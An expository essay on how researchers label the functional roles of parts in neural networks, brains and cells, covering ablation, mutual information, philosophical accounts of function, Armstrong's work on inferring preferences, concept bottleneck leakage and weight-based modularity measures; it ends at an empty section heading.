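# How researchers assign functional roles to the parts of neural networks, brains and cells

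## Parts, roles and labels

Trained neural networks, brains and living cells all consist of many interacting, unlabeled parts. Researchers name these parts for their functions based on experiments, whereas the programmer of a symbolic program names its parts before it runs. For example, neuroscientists call a patch on the underside of the human brain the fusiform face area because it is more active when a person looks at faces than at other objects. In language models, the parts called induction heads help a model continue a sequence that has already appeared once in its text. Biologists likewise call some genes stress-response genes.

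The names matter because a complete inventory of a system explains little. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that one could in principle write out a language model as a single mathematical function and still have no useful explanation of why it behaved as it did in a given case. A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts, what each can do, how they act on one another and how their organisation produces the behaviour. Neuroscientists have struggled for decades to give such explanations, and He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) argue that people who study artificial networks now face the same difficulty, including how to choose a suitable unit of analysis.

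Researchers assign roles to the parts of a system in two steps. First they choose a decomposition, a way of dividing the system into components, which are pieces that they measure or alter as units. Then they give a component a label, a word or phrase that states its role, meaning what it contributes to the behaviour of the whole system. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, treats every such label as a hypothesis that still needs testing. If the test fails, either the label or the decomposition may be wrong.

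Researchers can also start with a role and look for the component that performs it. The neuroscientists who found the fusiform face area, for example, were looking for a part of the brain that responds to faces.

### The basic objects

An artificial neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight set during training, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed rule, such as replacing any negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation.

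Most current language models are transformers, networks that hold a list of numbers for each word or word fragment in a text. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head assigns weights that add up to one across that position and all earlier ones. It uses these weights to mix what it reads from those positions, then writes the mixture into the current position. A researcher can therefore record where a head reads from and what it writes.

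If a layer of a network has 1,000 neurons, its state on one input is a list of 1,000 activations. Researchers can treat this list as a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space, in which each neuron is one axis. A direction between the axes represents a fixed weighted combination of many neurons. Researchers can measure how far the layer's state lies along such a direction as easily as they can read a single neuron's activation, so directions can serve as components too.

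A brain region is an area of tissue that researchers define by its anatomy or its responses. Much of the human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. The scan divides the brain into voxels, blocks typically two or three millimetres on a side, each pooling the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. In cells, the usual component is a gene, and researchers usually measure its expression, which is how much product the cell makes from it. Biologists commonly estimate expression by counting RNA copies.

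### A table of conditions by components

These measurements all fit into the same kind of table, and most labelling methods start from it. Each row is a condition under which researchers observe the system, such as a task, an image, a text or a growth medium. Each column is a component, and each entry is that component's measured response under that condition. A component's full column is its response profile. Researchers label the component by finding a description of the conditions that matches this profile.

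An imaginary heating controller shows how this goes wrong. It has two internal parts, A and B, whose readings run from 0 to 1.

| Condition | Part A | Part B | Heating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold and dark | 0.9 | 0.9 | on |
| Warm and bright | 0.1 | 0.1 | off |
| Cold and bright | 0.2 | 0.9 | on |
| Warm and dark | 0.8 | 0.1 | off |

Suppose an engineer has recorded only the top two rows of the table. Part A reads 0.9 when it is cold and dark and 0.1 when it is warm and bright, so "cold detector" and "dark detector" both fit the data. Ten thousand more readings under the same two conditions would not help the engineer choose between the labels, because cold and darkness would still always occur together. The lower rows separate them. Part A reads 0.2 when it is cold and bright and 0.8 when it is warm and dark. Averaged over the table, darkness raises the reading by 0.7 and cold raises it by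 only 0.1, so the engineer can reject "cold detector".

The engineer now takes part A out. The heating still comes on in the cold and goes off in the warmth, so part A responds to darkness but plays no role in the heating. Perhaps it dims the display at night. Part B looks like a better candidate, since its reading follows the heating through all four conditions, but the table would look the same if B were only an indicator lamp that the heating switches on. The engineer would have to remove B as well to find out.

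Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, describe the same problem with an imagined brain experiment. A researcher looks for activity that represents the ripeness of apples, but happens to use a variety in which ripe apples are red and unripe ones are green. Activity that tracks colour then looks like activity that tracks ripeness. She could separate the two by using a variety that can be green when ripe, just as a cold, bright day separates cold from darkness. But she has to think of colour first, and the original data give her no reason to. The label "dark detector" is still provisional for the same reason, because if the engineer took every dark reading at night, part A could be tracking the time of day.

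### Wrong pieces and wrong names

For part A, the division was correct but the first label was wrong. The division can just as easily be wrong. If the engineer's probe could not tell A from B, it might report their average, which is 0.9, 0.1, 0.55 and 0.45 down the four rows. That average responds partly to cold and partly to darkness. A better label would not give it a single role, so the engineer would need to divide the system differently.

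Many researchers studying artificial networks started with single neurons, following the view in neuroscience that the neuron is the basic unit of the nervous system. They found that individual neurons often respond to several kinds of thing, a property they call polysemanticity. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that attention heads are also polysemantic, while whole layers appear too coarse to be natural parts. These difficulties led researchers to study directions in activation space. Many now suspect that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, as one of a large set of almost perpendicular directions.

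However, a clear label does not prove that a network has been divided well. Researchers usually name a direction by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common, which often produces a plausible label even for directions chosen arbitrarily. The same review also describes work by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an early language model, in which people gave the same directions very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from.

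Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is one correct division into parts. Their example is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a few active elements at a time. Depending on the experimenter's choices, it yields a shorter list of broad components or a longer list of narrow ones, with no principled way to choose between them. Williams and colleagues point out that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which of these is the real level, and they would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. That seems right, and some divisions are still bad by this standard. For example, the average of A and B predicts both the heating and the light level worse than the separate readings do.

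### Four claims behind one label

Someone who calls a part an "X detector" may mean that it responds to X, that it carries information about X, that the system needs it for X, or that it computes X. Everyday scientific vocabulary does little to distinguish these meanings. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) surveyed 736 researchers, mostly neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers, and showed them descriptions of brain responses to faces. The neuroscientists and psychologists were willing to say that the brain "responds to" or "processes" the faces, and that it "carries information" about them. On average, they neither agreed nor disagreed that it "represents" them, although the great majority said near the end of the survey that cognition involves representations.

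To show that a component responds to X, researchers vary X, hold fixed other factors that could explain the response, and compare the measurements. They usually also want to know the component's selectivity, which is how much more strongly it responds to one kind of condition than to the others tested. Selectivity depends on which conditions were tested, so a face area's selectivity for faces over houses is unknown until someone measures its response to houses.

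A component carries information about X if one can infer X from its reading. Pohl and colleagues make this exact. Write s for the feature of interest and r for the response. The entropy H(s) is the uncertainty about s before anyone looks at r, and the mutual information I(s;r) is the amount by which looking at r reduces it. They define sensitivity as

I(s;r) / H(s),

which runs from 0, when r tells nothing about s, to 1, when r settles it.

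If the controller's four conditions are equally likely, the question "is it cold?" has an entropy of one bit. An engineer whose meter shows only "high" or "low" learns nothing about temperature from part A, so part A's sensitivity to temperature is 0, while its sensitivity to light is 1. An exact, noise-free meter shows 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 or 0.1, and each reading belongs to one condition. Part A then carries complete information about temperature too, even though temperature barely changes its reading and part A does nothing to control temperature.

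Successful decoding is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears. Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier to predict from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, and described this as extracting the model's internal belief. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann objected that a state carrying information counts as a belief only if the system uses it to produce behaviour that fits the state's content. According to Williams and colleagues, this objection led Marks and Tegmark to alter the relevant activations and check whether the model's outputs changed to match.

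A component's use depends on what lies downstream of it. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes a unit's receptive field, its sensitivity to the input, from its projective field, its effect on the output, and notes that activations reflect only the receptive field. Showing that a system needs a component for X, where X is now something the system does, therefore requires an intervention. The most direct is ablation, which means removing or silencing the component to see whether X fails. The evidence is much stronger if other abilities survive. The classic pattern is the double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs one ability and spares another, while damage to a second part does the reverse. A component can be needed without responding to anything in particular. For example, the controller's power supply is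 indispensable to the heating, but its reading may be the same in all four conditions.

Showing that a component computes X requires more evidence than any of this. Suppose that part B only passes on a thermometer's reading, and that a third part, C, compares that reading with the temperature the owner has set. To show that the comparison happens in C, the engineer has to vary both inputs. When the reading is 18 degrees, for example, C's output should be high with the dial at 20 and low with the dial at 16. She also has to check that neither input already contains the result of the comparison, because if one did, C would only be relaying it.

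Even then she would know what C computes but not how. He and colleagues illustrate the difference with a cash register, using a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr. The scheme separates what the machine does (it adds), how it does it (in decimal, carrying the ten, or in binary), and the devices that carry out the steps. If a label describes the intermediate steps of a computation, the evidence for it has to include those steps.

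### What philosophers mean by function

The word "function" has two established meanings in philosophy, and a label can be right on one of them and wrong on the other.

*Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) treats a part's function as a capacity that helps to explain some capacity of the system containing it. In Cummins's example, an assembly line can make its product because each station can do a simpler task and the tasks follow one another in an organised way. A worker's function is whichever of his abilities we use to explain how the line makes its product. Functions on this account are always relative to the capacity that someone wants to explain. The heart pumps and also makes a noise, and pumping counts as its function because we use it to explain how the body transports food, oxygen and waste. Part A has a function relative to the display, if it really does dim the display, but none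 relative to the heating.

One objection is that this account assigns functions too easily, because one could also "explain" the total noise of the circulatory system by the noise of its parts. Cummins accepts that this analysis differs from a useful one in degree. An analysis is worth more when the parts' capacities are simpler than the whole's and different in kind, so that the parts' organisation explains more. The noises of the circulatory system's parts are hardly simpler than the total noise and are the same kind of thing, so their organisation explains little.

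He also distinguishes having a function from being necessary. The left kidney removes waste from the blood, but a healthy person could lose it and the right kidney would do the work. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weaker evidence than one that breaks something. The engineer who removed part A also had evidence from the table, which showed that the heating went on and off regardless of A's reading. If there had been two interchangeable thermometers, she could have removed either one, seen no change and wrongly concluded that it did nothing.

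The other meaning goes back to a 1973 article by Larry Wright, which Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits with re-orienting the debate. Here a part's function is the effect that explains why the part is there. Hearts exist because they pump blood, and in organisms the explanation normally involves natural selection. On this account, pumping is still the function of a diseased heart that can no longer pump, whereas Cummins requires that the part be able to perform its function. Cummins also rejects the idea that a function explains a natural part's presence. Suppose a falling stone embeds itself in a mosaic and villagers tell the time by its shadow for centuries. The stone's function is to mark the hours, but this function doesn't explain how it got there.

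Researchers who remove or alter a component are testing its function in Cummins's sense, which is what it contributes now. A claim that the component was selected for its effect needs historical evidence, such as comparisons between species or, for a trained network, a record showing that training preserved the component because of that effect. Favela and Machery found a hint that working scientists do not usually think about function in terms of selection. They described to neuroscientists and psychologists a brain area that responds to faces but had once responded to a house. The scientists were generally unwilling to call that response a mistake, which would make sense if they had no view about what the area was supposed to do. Favela and Machery suspect, however, that the concept of representation is too imprecise to settle whether the response was a mistake.

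## Symbolic programs, whose parts are named in advance

A symbolic program works on symbols, which are short strings such as COLD or BIRD, by following rules that a programmer wrote. In a rule-based program, each rule pairs a condition with an action. The heating controller could run on the single rule "if COLD, then HEATING-ON", plus a line that makes COLD true whenever the thermometer reads below 18 degrees.

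A semantic network stores facts as nodes with named links between them. Suppose a programmer creates the nodes CANARY, BIRD and FLY, then joins CANARY to BIRD with an IS-A link and BIRD to FLY with a CAN link. She also writes a procedure that answers questions by looking for a CAN link at the node it is asked about and, if there is none, following the IS-A link and looking again. When a user asks whether canaries can fly, the program finds no CAN link at CANARY, moves to BIRD, finds the link to FLY and prints "yes".

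The names contribute nothing to this behaviour. The computer only checks whether two symbols are the same, so the programmer could replace CANARY with G1 and BIRD with G2 wherever they occur, and the program would go through the same steps to the same answer. Users could still type "canary" as long as the program's dictionary pointed that word to G1. She could also rename COLD as WARM throughout the heating program, and the heating would still come on below 18 degrees. What matters is what makes the symbol true and what happens when it is true. (A program that examined the spelling of its own symbols would be an exception.)

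### McDermott's renaming test

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers were misleading themselves with the names they gave to parts of their programs. He called these names "wishful mnemonics". Ireson-Paine, in a later summary under the same title, explains that they describe what the programmer would like the program to do rather than what it does. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes McDermott's main example, a researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND and so assumes what he ought to show. McDermott advised him to call the loop G0034 and see whether he could still convince himself, or anyone else, that it implements some part of understanding.

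McDermott applied the same test to semantic networks. Some programs used an IS-A link from HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND to represent the idea that happiness is a state of mind. *Truly Part of You* recounts that he renamed the second node and got IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which he thought looked "much more dubious". The essay then renames the remaining terms, leaving G1071(G1072, G1073), from which nobody could tell whether the program was about happiness, apples or hamburgers.

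This renaming makes even a good program look cryptic, and McDermott accepted that ordinary programmers gain a lot from naming structures by their purposes. But names differ in whether someone could work them out again from what the parts do. If a programmer renames a sorting routine G12, a stranger can give it a few lists, see that they come back in order and call it "sort". The HAPPINESS node does nothing that would let a stranger recover its name. *Truly Part of You* makes a similar point about an arithmetic program that only stores the statement that seven plus six is thirteen. If someone deletes the statement, the program cannot produce it again until a person retypes it. A stranger could identify a routine that really adds by testing it on pairs of numbers nobody has tried before.

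Names also encourage readers to credit a program with their own knowledge. Mitchell describes the expert systems of the 1980s, programs built from rules that human experts supplied. They often failed in new situations because the experts had relied on common sense that the rules didn't include. A doctor who reads "if FEVER and RASH, then suspect MEASLES" knows what a fever is, how to take a temperature and when a thermometer is probably broken, while the program has only the rule.

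Mitchell extends McDermott's criticism to the names of tests. By 2021 the best models had beaten the human scores on the General Language Understanding Evaluation, a widely used set of language tasks. But she argues that such tests cover only a narrow version of the ability they are named after, and that models can pass many of them by exploiting statistical shortcuts. The same problem affects the labelling of components, because researchers name conditions too. If a component is active during a "reading comprehension" task that a model can solve by matching words, calling it a comprehension component makes the same mistake.

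The name a programmer gives a part is still good evidence of what she meant it to do, and researchers who study a brain or a trained network lack this evidence.

### Armstrong's three levels of knowledge

In *Learning human preferences*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about an agent, a system that receives observations and acts. Black-box knowledge covers the agent's inputs and outputs, so that one can predict what it would do in any circumstances. White-box knowledge covers the algorithm inside, including its modules and how information flows between them. Structured white-box knowledge adds tags, which are labels for what each module does or means, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector".

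Complete access at one level gives complete knowledge at that level. For example, an engineer who can run the agent in any environment can find out any of its responses. Getting from one level to the next is the difficult part. Someone who has all the weights of a language model has white-box access but no tags. A programmer who writes a symbolic program has all three kinds of knowledge, if she has named its parts correctly. Armstrong thinks people have a mixture of black-box and structured white-box access to one another. We see what others do, and we use our theory of mind to infer, for instance, that a person who freezes on a stage is probably afraid.

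A system's behaviour does not determine which algorithm it runs. One can always add steps that do nothing, and two quite different algorithms can give the same output for every input, as with the cash register that adds in decimal or in binary. Armstrong's example is quantum mechanics, which physicists formulated once with matrices and once with waves before they showed that the two versions were equivalent. Engineers who infer models from a system's inputs and outputs usually choose one that suits their purpose, or decide beforehand which class of models to consider. One can also prefer the simplest algorithm, which Armstrong considers a very effective way to choose.

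The algorithm does not determine the tags either. In Armstrong's diagram of an agent, observations feed into a beliefs module and a preferences module, and both feed into an action selector. Suppose we erase the tags and try to put them back. If a tag is only a name, any module can have any tag, and Armstrong calls one "Tuna" to illustrate this. He therefore requires the tagged modules to have the same arrows between them as in the original diagram. This excludes "Tuna", but "beliefs" and "preferences" can still be swapped, because each module receives an arrow from the observations and sends one to the action selector.

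Observations arguably should not change preferences, but Armstrong keeps the arrow between them because real agents, including humans, are far from ideal. He does not want the method to fail because of one stray neuron or because two modules share some memory.

The boundaries between modules can also move. The diagram does not specify how large each module is, so we can expand the action selector until it contains almost the whole algorithm, and the "beliefs" and "preferences" modules merely pass information along. In the heating controller, we could draw one box around the comparison, the switch, and everything that processes the signals from the thermometer and the dial, and call it the action selector. The two wires entering the box would be the "beliefs" and the "preferences". The arrows would still match the diagram, but the labels would explain nothing.

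According to Armstrong, preferring simpler descriptions makes this worse. A sensible description has to specify where one module ends and the next begins, while the degenerate one can omit most of that. A researcher who chooses the simplest tagged description that fits the diagram will therefore tend to get a useless one.

### What the Occam's razor result proves

Armstrong bases this last step on earlier work. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, considered an observer who tries to work out what a person wants from what the person does. The person's policy, π, gives an action for every state of the world. A reward function, R, gives a number from −1 to 1 for every action in every state. A planner, p, takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair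 (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy if

p(R) = π.

They assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, which means that watching the person for longer cannot help.

They then prove that for every policy and every reward function there is a planner that makes the two compatible. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward and always return that policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

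Researchers usually get around results of this kind by preferring simpler hypotheses, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. They then construct three degenerate pairs. For a controller that turns the heating on when it is cold and off when it is warm, the pairs would look like this:

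| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Follows the policy whatever the reward | 0 for every action |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for "on when cold" and "off when warm", 0 otherwise |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for "on when cold" and "off when warm", 0 otherwise |

Each pair reproduces the policy exactly, and none of them mentions a comfortable temperature. To show that such pairs are simple, Armstrong and Mindermann start with the simplest compatible pair, whatever it may be. Running its planner on its reward function gives π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the three degenerate pairs. If those extra steps add at most c bits, then

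K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c.

They also prove that simplicity cannot distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If −p is the planner that reverses the sign of every reward before using it, then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Someone who wants money and pursues it sensibly therefore behaves the same as someone who wants to lose money but always pursues the opposite of what they want. The two descriptions have nearly the same complexity, because reversing both the planner and the reward takes very little code.

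These proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which c is small. Such a language has no agreed definition, and one could design a language in which the single character 0 encodes the sensible pair. The size of c also matters because, under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability. If c were ten bits, the theorem would still allow the sensible pair to be about a thousand times more probable than the degenerate ones.

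It therefore matters whether the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture. They argue that a sensible pair has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and a full description would have to include why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about which behaviour is rational, so any sensible pair contains choices that the policy does not settle. The argument seems plausible but, as they acknowledge, it is qualitative.

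They also considered whether other measures of simplicity would help. The planner that ignores its reward does about as well when running time counts alongside program length. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function would not exclude this planner, since its reward function is zero everywhere. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures of them that spread the complexity more evenly.

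The theorem is about planners and rewards that an observer infers from behaviour, and it does not mention modules. Armstrong extends it to tags by comparing an action selector that has absorbed the rest of the agent with a planner whose output does not depend on its reward. The comparison is apt, but unlike the theorem's observer, a researcher with white-box access knows which algorithm is running. The claim about simplicity is therefore an argument by analogy when applied to tags.

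### What Alice wants at the poker table

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking inside the agent does help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and must decide whether to call, which means matching his bet so that they compare hands, or fold, which means giving up the round. She has a very strong hand, three kings and two tens, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice may want to win money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win. The reward functions for these two motives are exact opposites in this situation.

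Two different algorithms would explain why Alice calls Bob's bet. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates that chance from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half. The cards suggest that she will win, and Bob's confidence suggests that she will lose, so both algorithms make her call. Someone who could read the code would conclude that the first Alice wants money, while the second wants Bob and is trying to lose to him.

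However, this conclusion depends on the names in the code. Suppose that the output of a component called WIN-CHANCE falls as Bob acts more confidently, and that Alice folds when the output is low. If she takes his confidence as a sign of strong cards, the name is right, and she folds to save her money. But if she thinks he acts confidently when his cards are poor, the same output could be her estimate of how strong his hand is. A low value would then mean that Bob's hand is weak, and Alice would be folding to let him win. The component's responses to Bob's behaviour fit both labels equally well.

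More observations could help us choose between "chance of winning" and "strength of Bob's hand". Suppose the component learns, and Bob acts confidently and then reveals a strong hand. The next time he acts that way, an estimate of Alice's chance of winning should be lower, while an estimate of Bob's strength should be higher. We can also look at Alice's cards. If the component's output rises when they improve and Bob's behaviour stays the same, "chance of winning" fits much better.

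Armstrong also describes a harder case, based on the word game Codenames. Bob gives a one-word clue, and Alice has to guess which of the words on the table he means. He says "aquatic" and means "dolphin", but the component that represents Bob's associations for Alice ranks "New York" closest to the clue, perhaps because the city is on the coast. The component also learns badly and becomes less accurate with every round. Its accuracy alone would hardly justify calling it a model of Bob. Yet it may belong to a larger component that becomes active whenever Alice sees Bob, and that she uses whenever she thinks about what he will do. In that case it is reasonable to call it a bad model of Bob. A label can be right even if the component is inaccurate, but the evidence for the label then has to come from the component's connections to the rest of the system.

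### Richer assumptions and two objections

Armstrong proposes specifying more of what the tags mean. Preferences, for example, are supposed to change much more slowly than beliefs, so a researcher could measure how much new observations alter each module and tag the one that changes less as "preferences". This would prevent swapping the two tags. For humans, he suggests narrowing the possible taggings further by adding many more assumptions, such as that sudden changes in preferences accompany large personal crises, or that a red face and shouting indicate anger.

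Armstrong stresses that people have to supply these assumptions, because observation can only reveal the algorithm. The assumptions can also be wrong. For example, someone's belief that the floor will hold her weight probably changes less in a year than her taste in music, so a rule based only on how fast things change would label that belief a preference. Armstrong is unsure how well the remedy will work. In his optimistic scenario, a few assumptions are enough to divide a human brain into plausible modules. In his pessimistic one, beliefs, preferences and biases are so entangled that even a large number of examples would not separate them.

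A commenter on *Learning human preferences* questioned whether preferences have to be part of the algorithm. An agent might have internal quantities a, b, c and d, and its preferences might be some function of them, f(a, b, c, d), that only an observer calculates. A simple thermostat, for example, contains a metal strip that bends as it cools until it touches a contact and closes the circuit. An observer can calculate the target temperature from how much the strip bends per degree and how far away the contact is, but no component stores it. A reply agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, and added that a label other than the programmer's own might be more useful for our purposes. This seems right, so a search for the "preference module" can fail even though the agent has preferences in this sense.

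Another commenter challenged the idea that simplicity favours degenerate descriptions. A program with reusable parts is shorter than one full of copied code, and the boundaries between the parts add very little length. Hockey teams, for instance, change ends after the first period. If a description of a team keeps its goal separate from its skills, only the goal has to change. Someone replied that the division into modules that gives the shortest program will probably not be the one that separates preferences from everything else, and that humans may find this division easy only because they already have a theory of mind.

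The hockey example does not refute the theorem, because the degenerate pairs can also benefit from the simplicity of a modular program. If the shortest program for a team's play separates goals from skills, then the planner that ignores its reward can contain that whole program, including the boundaries between its parts. The simplest description would still have the wrong tags, but a researcher could find the useful structure inside it. The comment is therefore a better guide to what white-box access offers than to what simplicity can do by itself.

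### Networks with named nodes

Some engineers try to combine the two approaches by training a network in which certain nodes have names from the start. (Researchers also work in the opposite direction, by testing whether a finished network follows an algorithm with named steps.) Koh and colleagues proposed a widely used design, the concept bottleneck model, in 2020. People first draw up a list of concepts, such as "yellow wings" and "hooked bill" for pictures of birds, and mark which of them apply to each training picture. One stage of the network then takes in a picture and outputs a number for every concept, and a later stage predicts the species from those numbers alone. Engineers can train both stages together by minimising

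error on the species + λ × error on the concepts,

where λ determines how much the concepts count. A user can then see which concepts led to a prediction. If the network has one of them wrong, she can correct the number and get a new prediction.

The name of such a node has much better support than UNDERSTAND did, because training ties the node to human judgements about many pictures. But training only requires the node's output to be close to those judgements, so small differences in the output can carry other information, as they did in the heating controller's part A. Researchers call this leakage when it happens in concept bottleneck models. Mahinpei and colleagues reported in 2021 that concept nodes carried information beyond the concepts they were named for, and that natural ways of preventing this did not fully work.

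A hypothetical example shows how leakage can mislead a user. Suppose a model has to tell apart two bird species, with 100 pictures of each, and its only concept is "yellow wings". All the birds have yellow wings, so a model that used only that concept would have to guess and would get 50% right. But if the concept's node outputs 0.95 for one species and 0.85 for the other, the later stage can use a threshold of 0.9 to classify every bird correctly. The node would still pass any ordinary check that it detects yellow wings, because its output is high for every bird that has them.

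An engineer can expose the leak by rounding the node's outputs to 0 or 1 before they reach the later stage. Every output becomes 1, and accuracy drops to 50%. She could also train the later stage on people's zeros and ones instead of the node's outputs, so that it never learns to use the decimals. This lowers accuracy, because the model can then use only the listed concepts. In joint training, leakage is more likely when the list omits something the species label depends on, because the later stage can get that information only through leakage.

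Leakage also undermines users' corrections. If a birdwatcher sees 0.85 for "yellow wings" and correctly raises it to 1, the model then assigns the bird to the wrong species, because 1 is above the line at 0.9.

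## Evidence from connections and weights

Engineers have a complete record of the connections and weights in a network they train, even if its nodes have no names. Neuroscientists have wiring diagrams of a few small brains, such as the fruit fly's, and biologists have partial maps of which genes regulate which. Researchers can use these records to divide a system into parts before observing its activity, by looking for groups of components with many connections inside them and few between them. The degree to which a system has such groups is its structural modularity. Functional modularity is the degree to which different functions depend on separable parts, so that damage can disrupt one function and spare another. A wiring diagram shows only structural modularity, so researchers who infer roles from it are assuming that the groups of connected components correspond to separate functions.

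### Near-decomposability

Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of AI, gave the classic reason for expecting such divisions to work in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them, though the weaker ones still matter. His example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, thick walls between its rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the temperature varies a lot from place to place at the start, then after a few hours the cubicles within each room are about equally warm, but the rooms still differ. After a few days the temperature is about the same throughout the building. A researcher can therefore study one room alone over a short period, and can study the whole building over a long period knowing only each room's average temperature.

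Simon thought complex systems would often consist of modules made of smaller modules, because evolution can assemble them faster from stable smaller parts. The review *Network architectures supporting learnability* reports this structure in the human brain, in metabolic, ecological and gene-regulatory networks, and in large organisations and the Internet.

However, near-decomposability depends on how strongly the parts affect one another, which isn't the same as how many connections they have. In the heating controller, a single wire between the comparison and the switch would carry everything the switch needs.

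### Scoring a division

Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced the most widely used score for a division, Q, in 2004. It is the share of connections that fall inside groups, minus the share that would fall inside them if someone rewired the system at random but left each node with the same number of connections. In symbols,

Q = (1/2m) Σ (A_ij − k_i k_j / 2m) δ_ij,

where the sum runs over all pairs of nodes i and j, m is the number of connections, and k_i is the number of connections at node i. A_ij is 1 if the two nodes have a connection and 0 otherwise, and δ_ij is 1 if they are in the same group and 0 otherwise.

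Take six nodes that form two triangles, 1-2-3 and 4-5-6, with one extra connection between nodes 3 and 4. Six of the seven connections lie inside a triangle, a share of 0.857. To find the share expected by chance, cut every connection in half, which leaves 14 loose ends, seven in each triangle. If we join the ends at random, both ends of a connection land in the first triangle a quarter of the time and in the second triangle another quarter, so the expected share is 0.5. Q is therefore 0.357. Other divisions of the same graph score lower:

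| Division | Share inside groups | Share expected by chance | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 | 0.857 | 0.500 | 0.357 |
| 1, 2 and 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.714 | 0.592 | 0.122 |
| All six together | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 4 and 3, 5, 6 | 0.286 | 0.500 | −0.214 |

A computer can search for the division with the highest Q. For g groups of equal size, Q can be at most 1 − 1/g, or 0.5 for two groups, so 0.357 is fairly high. But a search will usually find a division with a positive Q even in a random graph, so the score means little without a baseline.

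### Trained networks and their shuffled copies

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues made such a comparison for networks that classify images. They treated each neuron as a node and the absolute value of the weight between two neurons as the connection's strength. Instead of Q, they used a related score called the normalised cut, or n-cut, which is lower when the groups are more cleanly divided. For each group, they divided the strength of the connections leaving it by the total strength of the connection ends in it, then added the results. In the six-node graph, one of the seven connection ends in each triangle belongs to the connection that leaves, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29.

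A network with a few strong weights and many weak ones is easier to divide cleanly, wherever the strong weights are. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer of a trained network and divided the shuffled copies in the same way. The copies contain the same weights in different places, so if the original divides more cleanly, the reason must be how training arranged the weights.

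Their simplest networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and classified small pictures of clothes or handwritten digits. The researchers removed 90% of the connections towards the end of training. These networks reliably divided more cleanly than 98% of their shuffled copies, except when training had also penalised large weights. Each of six large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, divided more cleanly than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Results for medium-sized networks were less consistent and depended on the training method.

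The differences were real but small. Filan and colleagues divided each network in one set of ten digit classifiers into ten clusters. The average n-cut was 6.69, compared with 7.42 for the shuffled copies. Dividing by ten gives the average share of a cluster's connection strength that leads out of it, which was about 67% in the trained networks and 74% in the copies. All ten networks had a lower n-cut than any of their 320 shuffled copies, but most of their connection strength still crossed cluster boundaries. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of this work, describes such networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

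A very low n-cut can also be misleading. Some networks scored near zero because a few neurons were almost disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues retrained these networks because the score did not reflect how most of the neurons were organised.

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether the clusters also do different jobs. They split each cluster by layer and compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They removed each group and measured how much accuracy fell and whether it fell more for some image classes than others. They also generated an image to excite each group as strongly as possible, reasoning that one image can strongly excite many neurons only if they respond to related features.

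An unusually large number of the clusters were very important for accuracy, but the typical cluster did not always matter more than a random group of neurons. In a network trained on small colour photographs, for example, the average cluster found from the weights mattered less than a random group. The generated images usually excited clusters more than random groups, so the neurons in a cluster probably respond to related features. But removing a cluster rarely hurt particular classes, such as dogs or trucks, more than others. In most of the networks, it affected the classes more evenly than removing a random group did.

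Clusters based on weights did about as well in these tests as clusters based on which neurons were active together, which is encouraging for researchers with only a wiring diagram. Hod and colleagues present their method as a way to find groups worth investigating, because it cannot identify what a group does.

### Goals that vary in parts

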